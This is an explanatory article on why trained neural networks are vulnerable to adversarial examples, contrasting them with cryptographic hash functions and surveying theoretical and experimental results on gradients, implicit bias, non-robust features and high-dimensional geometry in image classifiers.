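# Why learned models are hard to make hash-like: robustness to small input changes and ease of gradient-based training

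## What would it mean for a learned model to be hash-like?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep answering correctly when someone slightly alters its input to cause a mistake. Neural networks, the models behind most current AI, have little of it unless their designers take special measures. This is partly because training works by calculating how small changes to the model would affect its errors, and an attacker can run almost the same calculation to find small changes to an input that cause an error.

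Nobody can push a cryptographic hash function, such as the SHA-256 function that Bitcoin uses, towards a chosen output in this way. A learned model would be hash-like if its output responded to small input changes so unpredictably that no efficient search could steer it. But gradient descent, the standard training method, cannot learn functions of that kind, and such a function would make a terrible classifier.

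### Classifiers and how they learn

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network computes this function through layers of simple arithmetic operations, whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Large networks have billions of weights. The network computes a probability for each label and returns the most probable one.

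The loss measures how bad an answer is. For classifiers it is often the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct label. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives about 0.7, and 0.01 gives about 4.6. Almost any small change to the weights changes this loss slightly. The number of wrong answers is a simpler measure, but most small changes to the weights leave it the same, and the rest make it jump.

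Gradient descent uses the loss to set the weights. The parameter gradient is the direction of change in the weights that raises the loss fastest. The training program takes a small step in the opposite direction, recomputes the gradient on a fresh batch of examples, and repeats this many thousands of times. Backpropagation makes this practical. It works back from the loss through the layers using the chain rule, and finds how every weight affects the loss in a single pass. Without it, a program would have to nudge each weight separately and rerun the network each time.

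Backpropagation can also compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, with the weights held fixed. This input gradient is the direction in which changing the input raises the loss fastest, and an attacker moves the input in that direction.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The name comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which moved each pixel value in a photograph up or down by the same tiny amount, depending on the sign of the input gradient. The amount matched the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record, which is too small for people to see. GoogLeNet, an image classifier built at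 Google, changed its label from "panda" to "gibbon", as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts.

Any claim about robustness needs a perturbation budget, which is the largest change an attacker may make to an input, measured by a stated norm. A norm reduces a change across many pixels to one number. The max norm takes the largest change to any single value, while the Euclidean norm takes the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The panda attack is small by either norm. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the image measures 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, changing all 150,528 values by 1/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 1.5. Two typical photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, are about 130 apart, according to *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples (Davis, 2024).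 Davis adds that the budget has to stay small because an attacker with a large enough budget can turn any picture into any other, and the new label is then correct.

Random changes of similar size do almost nothing. Szegedy and colleagues measured this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For two small networks, tailored changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in either. With noise ten times stronger, people could hardly read the digits, but the classifier still got about half of them right. An attacker could also choose in advance which wrong answer the network would give. In another experiment, the researchers altered a set of unrelated photographs by less than one percent of the pixel range, and AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled all of them "ostrich".

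An ordinary network, then, handles random input changes well but handles changes chosen to fool it badly. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, security researcher Nicholas Carlini says that gradient descent is basically the only way to make adversarial examples. That is a slight exaggeration, since some attacks don't use gradients, but it explains why a function with no usable gradient appeals to defenders.

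### Cryptographic hash functions

A cryptographic hash function maps a message of any length to an output of fixed length. With SHA-256 the message can be a single word or an entire film, and the output is 256 bits either way. The same message always gives the same output, and anyone can compute it quickly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approves hash functions for federal use, and NIST's *Hash Functions* page sets out three properties that it expects of them:

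- One-wayness, also called preimage resistance: given a randomly chosen output, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces it.
- Second-preimage resistance: given one input, nobody can feasibly find a different input with the same output.
- Collision resistance: nobody can feasibly find a collision, meaning any two different inputs that share an output.

*Recommendation for Applications Using Approved Hash Algorithms* (Dang, 2012) quantifies "feasibly" by giving a property a strength of N bits if breaking it takes about 2^N operations. SHA-256 has 256 bits of one-wayness, meaning an attacker can do no better than try inputs until one works. Its collision resistance is only 128 bits, because an attacker looking for a collision can compare every output with every other. A set of 2^128 outputs contains about 2^255 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 2^-256, so a collision becomes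 likely at around that many outputs.

Collisions in SHA-256 must exist, because there are more possible messages than outputs. Its security depends on nobody being able to find them. Experience supports this, but no one has proved it. Similar confidence in SHA-1, an older design, failed when researchers found a way to produce collisions with less work than the intended 2^80 operations. NIST disallowed SHA-1 for digital signatures at the end of 2013. As of 2024, after many attempts, researchers had found collisions only in weakened versions of SHA-256.

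A hash is hard to steer in large part because of the avalanche effect, in which flipping one bit of the input changes about half the bits of the output. The strict avalanche criterion requires every output bit to flip with probability one half whenever any single input bit flips. *Relaxation of Strict Avalanche Criterion on All SHA-256 Sub-Function Combinations* (2026) describes a test of SHA-256 on a million inputs, covering all 131,072 pairs of an input bit and an output bit. After the full 64 rounds of scrambling, the flip rate for every pair was within 0.27 percentage points of 50%.

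For example, Bitcoin Wiki's *Proof of work* page lists the SHA-256 outputs, in hexadecimal, for two messages that differ only in their last character, which is "0" in one and "1" in the other. These characters differ by one bit in the usual text encoding.

```
Hello, world!0
1312af178c253f84028d480a6adc1e25e81caa44c749ec81976192e2ec934c64

Hello, world!1
e9afc424b79e4f6ab42d99c81156d3a17228d6e1eef4139be78e948a9332a7d8
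```

The two outputs differ in 143 of their 256 bits. Two random outputs would differ in 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 8, so this pair is unremarkable.

The example on Bitcoin Wiki then turns to a search for an output that starts with 16 zero bits. The only method is to add 0, 1, 2 and so on to the end of the message and check each output. The search succeeds on the 4,251st try, which is lucky, because the average is 65,536. The two outputs just before the successful one begin with 6e11 and c004, and neither gives any hint that success is near. With a gradient, the searcher would know which small change brings the goal closer, but a hash provides no gradient.

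### Stability and resistance to steering

People who want a hash-like model usually want two properties, which they do not always separate. The first is stability, meaning that no change within the perturbation budget alters the output. The second is resistance to steering, meaning that an attacker seeking a particular output can do no better than trying inputs blindly. SHA-256 is highly resistant to steering, but it is about as unstable as a function can be. Cryptographers deliberately give hashes high sensitivity, which is how much or how often an output changes when the input changes slightly.

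Even a hash's resistance to steering does not carry over to a classifier, because it depends on the length of the output. A blind try hits a chosen 256-bit output with probability 2^-256, so an attacker needs about 2^256 tries on average, or roughly 10^77. Suppose instead that a classifier sorts photographs into ten classes and its labels are as unpredictable as a hash. (One could build it by computing the SHA-256 output of each image and assigning a tenth of the possible outputs to each label.) Each try has a one in ten chance of producing the attacker's chosen label, so the attacker needs about ten tries on average. An attacker who will accept any wrong label needs only about 1.1. With a thousand classes, reaching a chosen label takes about a thousand tries, which a computer can still make easily.

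Shortened hashes have this problem too. By Dang's rule, cutting a SHA-256 output down to 96 bits reduces its collision resistance from 128 bits to 48. A label chosen from ten is far shorter, at about 3.3 bits.

The ten-class labeller would be useless even if nobody attacked it. Changing one pixel imperceptibly would redraw the label at random from the ten classes, so the label would change nine times in ten even though the right answer stayed the same. The labeller could therefore be right only about as often as a random guess, and noise in a camera sensor would do as much damage as any adversary.

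A learned model should therefore imitate only one property of SHA-256, which is that its collisions exist in enormous numbers but nobody can find them. For a classifier, this means being stable almost everywhere, as an ordinary trained network is under random noise, and having remaining errors that no efficient search can find. A hash makes its collisions hard to find through the avalanche effect, and a classifier would have to hide its errors some other way.

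### Errors that do not exist and errors that nobody can find

Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, draw the distinction that this target needs. A classifier has information-theoretic robustness if harmful small changes do not exist, or are rare, whatever computing power the attacker has. It has computational robustness if harmful small changes may exist but no efficient attacker can find them. "Efficient" has its usual meaning in computer science: the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. (The formal definition takes the shape of a game between a challenger and an attacker.)

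Most of cryptography relies on the weaker guarantee. When someone encrypts a long message with a short key, an attacker with unlimited computing power can always break the encryption, but people use it anyway because no real attacker has unlimited power. Machine learning might have to rely on a similar guarantee. For certain mathematically simple kinds of data, such as points drawn from a bell curve in many dimensions, several groups have proved that adversarial examples are unavoidable under common norms. Those proofs do not cover photographs or speech, whose distributions nobody can yet describe precisely. If similar results held for photographs, information-theoretic robustness would be impossible for them, but computational robustness might still be possible.

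Garg and colleagues showed that the gap between the two can be real. They constructed a learning task with a classifier that an attacker with unlimited computing power can fool but an efficient attacker cannot, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. The task is artificial, and they left open whether anyone could do the same for a practical problem such as image classification.

Training is the other difficulty. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote in 2014 that "models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb", and they hoped that better optimisation methods would train models that behave more stably around each input. A decade later, Davis called gradients a "double-edged sword" because the properties that make it easy to work out how to adjust a model so that it classifies an image correctly also make it easy to work out how to adjust the image so that the model misclassifies it.

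Davis describes a 2018 exchange in which two AI alignment researchers disagreed about whether this defect dooms the whole approach or can be fixed with more effort. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to keep producing "weird squiggles", special inputs that look ordinary but break the learned function, and doubted that more computing power would remove them. Paul Christiano guessed that classifying every perturbed image correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most images correctly, and that with enough of both, training on adversarial examples would probably work. Davis, who claims no expertise, leaned cautiously towards thinking that the squiggles can be removed, but granted that it may be too early to tell.

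Yudkowsky's prediction was about whether the squiggles are "findable by powerful intelligence", while Christiano's was about whether a large enough network would make any errors on the perturbed images. A model whose errors were as hard to find as SHA-256 collisions would count against Yudkowsky's prediction without supporting Christiano's. It is an open question whether gradient descent, or any other practical way of learning, can produce such a model.

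## Why does the gradient that trains a model also help an attacker?

In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini told alignment researchers, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." This surprised Carlini because nobody can run gradient descent on ordinary software, such as a compiled C++ program, to find its bugs. People have to find them one by one.

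Backpropagation can compute both the parameter gradient and the input gradient, so the claim is close to a truism if it is only about what can be computed. Text complicates this, as Carlini points out, because a word cannot change by a tiny amount. For an attack to succeed, the input gradient must also be large enough, and keep pointing in a useful direction for long enough, that the model gives a wrong answer before the attacker uses up the perturbation budget. Whether training produces such gradients depends on the network and the data.

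### The link between the two gradients

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, start from the fact that most networks begin by multiplying the input by a matrix of weights. Call the input x, the first layer's weight matrix W1 and all the other weights W2, so that the model's output is f(W1 x, W2). Backpropagation works back from the output to the first layer and arrives at delta, a list with one number per first-layer neuron. Each number is the rate at which the output changes when that neuron's entry in W1 x changes. One more multiplication gives either gradient:

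```
first-layer parameter gradient = delta x^T
input gradient                 = W1^T delta
```

The T means that rows and columns are swapped. The derivative for the weight that connects pixel j to neuron i is delta_i times x_j. The derivative for pixel j is the sum, over all the neurons, of each neuron's delta times the weight connecting it to pixel j. Both formulas use the same delta, and calculating delta takes most of the computation. By the chain rule, multiplying both derivatives by the same number gives the gradients of the loss instead of the output.

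Ma and Ying use these formulas to show that the length of the input gradient is at most ||W1|| / ||x|| times the length of the parameter gradient, where ||x|| is the Euclidean length of the input and ||W1|| is the largest factor by which W1 can stretch a vector. This upper bound limits how large the input gradient available to an attacker can be. Carlini's claim needs a lower bound, which would guarantee that a model with a large parameter gradient also has a large input gradient.

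If the rows of W1 are linearly independent, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others, then W1^T delta is nonzero whenever delta is nonzero. The size of the input gradient is then at least some fixed fraction of the size of the parameter gradient, though the fraction may be small.

If the first layer has more neurons than the input has values, the rows cannot be independent, and the guarantee can fail. For example, suppose a network has a single input value x and two neurons, which compute ax and bx, and it outputs the difference, ax − bx. If a and b both equal 1, the output is 0 for every x, so the input gradient is 0 and an attacker has no gradient to follow. Training can still follow the parameter gradient, which is (x, −x). However, one training step makes a and b unequal, and the input gradient becomes nonzero.

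Exact cancellation of this kind seems to be rare in practice. Ma and Ying trained many copies of two networks, varying the step size and batch size. The first was a simple network trained on FashionMNIST's small pictures of clothing, and the second was VGG-11, a deeper image classifier trained on CIFAR-10's small colour photographs. For each copy, they measured the typical length of the output's gradient with respect to the weights and with respect to the input. In both experiments, the two lengths were closely correlated across the copies.

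### How small changes add up

A nonzero gradient is not enough for an attack. Suppose a model takes 10,000 input values, each of size about 1, multiplies each by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and adds the results to get a score. The sign of the score determines which of two labels the model assigns. If the weights are unrelated to the particular input, the 10,000 terms mostly cancel, and the score typically has a magnitude of about 1.

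An attacker now moves every input value by 0.01, up or down according to the sign of its weight. Each move shifts the score by 0.0001, but all 10,000 shifts go the same way, so the score changes by 1. That is often enough to flip the label, although no input value has changed by more than about one percent. If the moves go up and down at random instead, the shifts mostly cancel, and the score typically changes by about 0.01. The attacker's moves therefore change the score about 100 times as much as random ones. This ratio is the square root of the number of input values, so it grows as inputs get larger.

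Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to this kind of build-up. They suspected that neural networks, despite their many layers, behave too much like linear functions such as this one.

However, the example depends on the score being small. Suppose instead that the input value is 1 wherever the weight is positive and −1 wherever it is negative. The score is then 100, and the attacker has to move every value by 1, its full size, to change the label. For a linear function, the Euclidean distance to the nearest label change is the size of the score divided by the length of the gradient. A model is easy to attack when this ratio is small compared with the length of the input, and training could in principle make the ratio large.

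### Random networks are nearly linear

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that Goodfellow's suspicion is correct for networks with random weights. Their theorem covers networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs and output the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The input has d values and Euclidean length √d. With high probability, the score's magnitude is at most a constant, the input gradient's length is at least another constant, and the gradient barely changes within a distance of the input much smaller than √d. One step of constant length along the gradient therefore flips the sign of the score, and that step is only about 1/√d as long as the input.

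The gradient stays nearly constant because a ReLU neuron is linear except at the point where it switches on, and a short step moves few neurons past that point. A step of length 1 from an input with 150,528 values (a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels) switches at most about 1.3% of the neurons on average, according to a bound in the proof.

The theorem holds when the number of neurons exceeds a power of the logarithm of d and stays below roughly exp(d^0.24). This includes networks with far more neurons than inputs, where the algebra in the first layer offers no guarantee. With random weights, the contributions to the input gradient are very unlikely to cancel. Bubeck and colleagues add that for ReLU networks, the attacker can use one fixed direction, computed from the weights alone, instead of the gradient at the particular input.

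Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to any fixed number of layers, provided that no layer is vastly wider than another. The constants get worse as layers are added, and the conclusion fails for very deep networks. When the depth grows as a power of the input size, a random network can compute nearly the same output for every input, so no small change can flip the label.

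*Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2023) extends the near-linearity result to networks with no upper limit on width and to a much larger family of neurons, including ones that aren't smooth. The proof needs the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction around the input. The paper also describes a case in which small changes to the input don't affect the output. If each neuron outputs 0 until its weighted sum exceeds 1, and the input is so short that no sum comes close to 1, the whole network outputs 0 before and after any small change. Carlini's claim still holds in this case, because the parameter gradient at that input is also zero, which makes the model as hard to train on that input as it is to attack.

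### Networks that training barely changes

The theorems above describe a network with random weights, before training starts. Such a network has learned nothing, so flipping its label does not cause a meaningful mistake. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) extends the argument to trained networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values. Theorists call this lazy training, and they study it a great deal because very wide networks can learn this way and because a network whose weights barely change is simple enough to analyse.

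The theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks and inputs of length 1. It assumes that training moves each neuron's incoming weights from their initial values by at most a constant divided by √m, where m is the number of neurons. Moving any given input by a single gradient step of length about 1/√d then flips its predicted label with high probability. This holds for any training method that keeps the weights within that limit, including training on adversarial examples. For any distribution of inputs of length 1, the error rate under attack is at least 90%.

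The theorem requires the number of neurons to lie between d^2.4 and a constant times exp(d^0.24). If the unspecified constant is 1, no width satisfies both limits until d, the number of input values, reaches about three million, so the theorem is best read as a statement about very large inputs. Experiments by Wang and colleagues give some evidence that the effect also occurs at ordinary sizes. They found that accuracy under attack dropped sharply at about the predicted budget, and that robustness improved when they let the weights move further from their starting values. The second result suggests that the theorem is less informative about networks that change a lot during training.

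### Which solutions gradient descent reaches

A large network can usually fit its training data in many ways, and gradient descent tends to find some of these solutions and not others. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias. They first studied it to explain why trained networks do well on new data, but it can also lead to fragile networks even when robust ones exist.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved this for two-layer ReLU networks of any width. They analysed gradient flow, an idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and used an earlier theorem about where it leads. Once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, further training moves the weights towards a solution of a max-margin problem. The problem is to find the smallest weights that still give every training example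 a score of at least 1 on the correct side. (Strictly, training reaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a solution, which may not be the best one.)

For a linear classifier, solving this problem also puts the training examples as far as possible from the boundary between the labels. Vardi and colleagues showed that the two goals can conflict in a ReLU network. Their training examples have length √d and are nearly at right angles to one another, and each class contains a substantial fraction of them. For such data, there is a network that an attacker can fool only with a change of length proportional to √d. But gradient flow reaches a network that can be fooled by a change of length about √(d/n), where n is the number of training examples. The same change, added to the examples in one class and subtracted from those in the other, flips the network's label for every training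 example.

The main weakness of this theorem is that it needs inputs nearly at right angles to each other, which is possible only if there are fewer training examples than values in each input. It also concerns attacks on the training examples, while users care about new inputs. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed both limits by assuming that the data fall into k clusters, each with one label. Only the cluster centres then have to be nearly at right angles, and each cluster can supply many examples. The number of clusters still has to be modest, at most about √d if the centres point in random directions and the clusters are as wide as the proof allows. The trained network classifies new inputs correctly, but a change of length about √(d/k) is enough to flip its classification of almost any of them. A robust network for the same data withstands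 changes of length up to √d/8.

To see why, suppose each input has 10,000 values and the inputs fall into 100 clusters, 50 in each of two classes. The cluster centres are vectors of length 100 at right angles to one another. For simplicity, every input sits exactly on its cluster's centre.

One network that classifies these inputs has a single neuron per class, whose weights point along the average of that class's 50 centres. An attacker can fool it by subtracting a little of all 50 centres in the correct class and adding a little of all 50 in the wrong class. Each change affects the score, so their effects add up as they did in the linear example, and the score reaches zero once the input has moved a distance of 10. Another network has one neuron per cluster, with a threshold that keeps the neuron's output at 0 unless the input is near that cluster's centre. Only one neuron is active around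 each input, so nudging the input towards the other 99 centres doesn't change the score, and the attacker has to move the input a distance of about 50 to bring the score to zero.

Both networks classify all unaltered inputs correctly, but the fragile averaging network does so with smaller weights. If every centre must get a score of at least 1, its squared weights can add up to as little as 0.28, while those of the network with 100 separate neurons must add up to at least 2. The max-margin solution is the one with the smallest sum, and sharing a neuron among 50 clusters reduces that sum considerably.

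*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves that ordinary gradient descent produces this particular averaging network in a finite number of steps, which Frei and colleagues had not shown. After training, each neuron's weights are close to a multiple of the sum of the centres in its class, and accuracy under attack is nearly zero for changes of length about √(d/k). The proof makes strict assumptions. The centres must be exactly at right angles, the starting weights and the step size must be very small, only the first layer learns, and d must be at least of the order of k^10. Ignoring constants, ten clusters would require ten billion input values. Li and colleagues say that weaker conditions may be enough, and they saw the same averaging in an experiment with ten clusters and 3,072 input values.

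The theorems establish that gradient descent can miss a robust network that fits the data equally well. They do not prove that averaging makes large image classifiers fragile, because photographs do not come in clusters at right angles and modern networks have many more than two layers. The fragility may instead come from patterns in the data that predict the label but are easy to disturb.

### When gradient training finds the robust network

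Small changes to the set-up can reverse the result. Li and colleagues kept the same clusters but labelled each training example with its cluster instead of only its class. Gradient descent then learned separate neurons for separate clusters, and the resulting two-class model was as robust as possible, up to a constant factor. Fragile networks can also fit the finer labels perfectly, but here the implicit bias of gradient descent favoured robust ones.

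They found a similar effect on real images. They trained ResNet18, a standard image network, to sort the photographs of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five classes. One version learned from the two group labels. Another learned all ten classes, and they then combined its answers into the two groups. The ten-class version kept more of its accuracy under attack, as did the ten-class version of a network that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even.

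Changing the neurons can also make a network more robust. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replaced the ReLU neuron with one that raises its output to a power p and then rescales it. This weakens a neuron's response when the input and the neuron's weights point in different directions. In the example with 100 clusters, a neuron that averages 50 centres is poorly aligned with each of them, and with p = 3 its response to each falls by a factor of 50. A neuron aligned with a single centre keeps its full response, so sharing one neuron among many clusters is no longer an advantage.

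For k tight clusters with centres of length 1, Min and Vidal proved that changes slightly longer than 1/√k can fool the averaging classifier, while the classifier with separate neurons withstands changes up to about 0.71, half the distance between two centres. No classifier could do better. In 2024 they could only conjecture that training finds these classifiers. Li and colleagues proved the ReLU part of the conjecture in their own setting. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) proved that, with the modified neuron, gradient flow reaches an optimally robust classifier without using any adversarial examples.

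This is a counterexample to the strong reading of Carlini's claim. Anyone can follow the model's input gradient, but for nearly all inputs the attacker uses up the budget before the label changes. The data are artificial. The theorem does not contradict the earlier ones, because they concern ordinary ReLU neurons. The neurons also can't be made too selective. Min and Vidal noted in 2024 that if p is too large, the neurons output almost nothing for almost every input, so the parameter gradient vanishes and training stalls.

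Gradient flow assumes infinitely many tiny steps, so it also leaves out how many steps training takes in practice. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, measured this for a network with two ReLU neurons and two training examples, at −1 and 1, with opposite labels. The most robust place for the boundary is 0, halfway between them. Gradient descent does move the boundary there, but for almost all starting weights the remaining error shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t), where t is the number of steps. Halving the error therefore means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to about a million.

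Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that larger networks are very unlikely to avoid this, because the same slow dynamics can arise inside them, but they have not proved it. Slow convergence also does not always mean a large error. In their model, the error is roughly a constant that depends on the starting weights, divided by a quantity that grows like ln(t). If the constant is small, the boundary is close to the best position early on.

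### Flat minima and smooth functions

Ma and Ying used their upper bound to argue that gradient training also tends towards smoothness. Suppose a network fits every training example exactly under the squared-error loss. The parameter gradient of the loss is then zero, so training stops, but changing the weights would still change the output. The squared length of the output's parameter gradient, averaged over the training examples, equals the total curvature of the loss landscape at that point. At a flat minimum, where the loss rises slowly in every direction, the output therefore has small parameter gradients at the training examples. By the bound, it also has small input gradients there, as long as the first-layer weights are not large and the inputs are not tiny.

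Stochastic gradient descent, which usually computes each step from a small batch of examples, tends to settle in flat minima because its noisy steps push it out of sharp ones. Large steps and small batches strengthen this effect. In Ma and Ying's experiments, networks trained with those settings had the smallest output gradients with respect to both the parameters and the input. Because the two gradients share the same delta, whatever shrinks the parameter gradient also limits the input gradient, which makes the attacker's task harder.

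The protection this gives may be limited. The bound applies at the training examples, and Ma and Ying can extend it to new inputs only if those lie close to the training data. It also limits the gradient's length, but not its length relative to the score. The linear model with 10,000 inputs has a gradient of length 1, which is modest for an input of length 100, but an attacker can still often flip its label by moving each value by 0.01.

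## Are adversarial examples caused by smooth functions or by the training data?

Hash-like models are appealing on the assumption that smooth functions cause adversarial examples. "Smooth" can mean shallow, so that small input changes have small effects, or predictable, so that the slope changes slowly and the gradient stays useful over some distance. The linear model with 10,000 inputs is perfectly predictable, but it is steep enough for an attacker to flip its label. Steepness puts errors within the perturbation budget, and the attacker can find them easily by following the gradient because the slope is predictable.

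*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that near-linearity cannot fully explain adversarial examples. Some occur where the network is far from linear, and less linear networks have not proved more robust. The paper attributes much of the vulnerability to the training data.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, such as a measure of how furry an image looks. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and with δ standing for a change within the perturbation budget, a feature can have two properties:

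```
useful:  the average of y f(x) is above zero
robust:  the average of y f(x + δ) stays above zero
         even if an attacker picks the worst δ for each x
```

A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but an attacker can reverse that correlation with changes too small for people to notice. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns to use both robust and non-robust features.

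To test whether real photographs contain non-robust features, the researchers trained a standard network on CIFAR-10. They then altered each training image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5, so that the network assigned it a chosen wrong class, and changed its label to match. An image labeled "deer" might still look like a cat to people. They trained a new network on only these altered images and tested it on normal photographs. They repeated the experiment with a version of ImageNet that has nine broad classes.

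| Training data | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal ImageNet images (nine classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, every class relabelled as the next one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. Every cat was labeled a deer and every deer a dog, so a network that had learned from visible shapes would call real cats deer and score close to zero, well below the 10% expected from random guessing on CIFAR-10. The network must have learned from the invisible changes, so those changes contain patterns that also occur in normal photographs and predict their labels. The random version is less conclusive because the alterations can also slightly strengthen visible features of the new class, as the researcher Gabriel Goh pointed out.

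Ilyas and colleagues also tried removing the non-robust features, using a network made robust by adversarial training (training on adversarial examples). For each training image, they adjusted an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same activations as the original in the robust network's last hidden layer. A network trained in the ordinary way on the resulting images had 85.4% accuracy on normal images and 48.2% under attack with changes of Euclidean length up to 0.25. The same training on the original images gave 95.3% and 4.5%. The data must therefore account for much of the fragility, but not all of it, since the robust network kept 82.5% accuracy under the same attack.

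### Errors that belong to one network

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that contain no such patterns. Nakkiran used an ordinary gradient attack on one network, with an added term that kept ten other networks, trained separately on the same task, confident in the correct class. With input changes limited to a Euclidean length of 2.5, these attacks fooled the original network 99.3% of the time but produced the intended error in a newly trained network only 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for ordinary attacks.

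Nakkiran then repeated the experiment in which every class takes the next one's label. A network trained on ordinary adversarial examples classified 33.2% of normal test images correctly. A network trained on the new kind classified 2.8% correctly and labeled 70.8% as the next class, as a network that had learned from visible shapes would. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for errors of this type, which are blind spots in one particular set of weights.

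In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had never meant to rule out bugs. They had argued that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because attacks can also exploit patterns that predict the label. They added that Nakkiran's result strengthens the link between their two measurements by showing that perturbations that do not fool other networks are also useless for training them. The two sets of experiments are compatible, and a defender has to deal with both the bugs and the predictive patterns.

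Nakkiran also described a task in which adversarial examples arise because the learned function is not smooth enough. Each image is all black or all white, with a little random noise around pixel values of −1 or 1, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. To fit a wrong label, the network has to change its output sharply between nearly identical images. The network was robust when Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, before it had memorised the wrong labels.

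### Rare errors in many dimensions

Fragility can also appear when every label is correct and the classes are far apart. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell apart points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. A ReLU network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. An attack that followed the input gradient while staying on the sphere still found errors. On the inner sphere, these were on average 0.18 from a random starting point, while two random points are typically about 1.41 apart.

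A simpler network, whose neurons square their inputs, allows an exact analysis. Its boundary between the classes is a stretched sphere, which in suitably rotated coordinates z has the equation

```
a1 z1² + a2 z2² + ... + a500 z500² = 1
```

The network makes no errors if every coefficient lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors in ten million samples from each sphere, yet well over half of its coefficients were outside this range. A random point spreads its length over all 500 directions, so the effects of coefficients that are too large and too small cancel out. An attacker can move the point towards the directions where the coefficients are too large, so that these effects no longer cancel.

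The same network reached a perfect solution when it was given fresh points throughout training. But when Gilmer and colleagues started it at a perfect solution and kept training, adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps, even though the average loss was falling. Gradient descent was improving the network's typical performance while making its worst case worse.

They also proved that rare errors must be close to most points, whatever model makes them. On the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about

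```
(number of standard deviations that matches the error rate) / √n
```

where n is the number of coordinates. For a 1% error rate the numerator is 2.3, so with 500 coordinates the distance is at most about 0.10. For an error rate of one in ten million it is 5.2, and the distance is at most about 0.23. Reducing the error rate by a factor of 100,000 therefore little more than doubles the possible distance. The proof uses no property of neural networks, so making the model less smooth would not avoid the limit. Only a model with practically no errors escapes it. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that its authors argue gives a near-perfect classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data.

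### Do the theorems apply to photographs?

The spheres theorem is an example of concentration of measure, the tendency of points in many dimensions to crowd into a thin part of the space. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, illustrate it with a sphere of radius 1 whose northern half is one class and southern half another. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so the square of its height above or below the equator averages 1/n. At most a fraction 1/√n of the points are therefore more than 1/n^(1/4) above or below the equator. With 150,528 coordinates, as in a typical ImageNet picture, at least 99.7% of the points lie within about 0.05 of the equator. Even the correct classifier changes its answer when a tiny move takes one of these points across the equator, although in this example the new answer is also correct.

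Other theorems in the survey give similar results for any classifier, provided each class is spread widely enough through the space. Photographs may not meet this condition. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) gives an example on the sphere in which a classifier is quite robust when each class occupies only a small region.

Gilmer and colleagues found a similar gap for handwritten digits. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was 1.3. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits but lay at an average distance of 6.59. This is possible because digits vary widely in a few directions and very little in most others, whereas a sphere extends equally in every direction. The geometry of the digits would therefore allow much more robustness than the network had.

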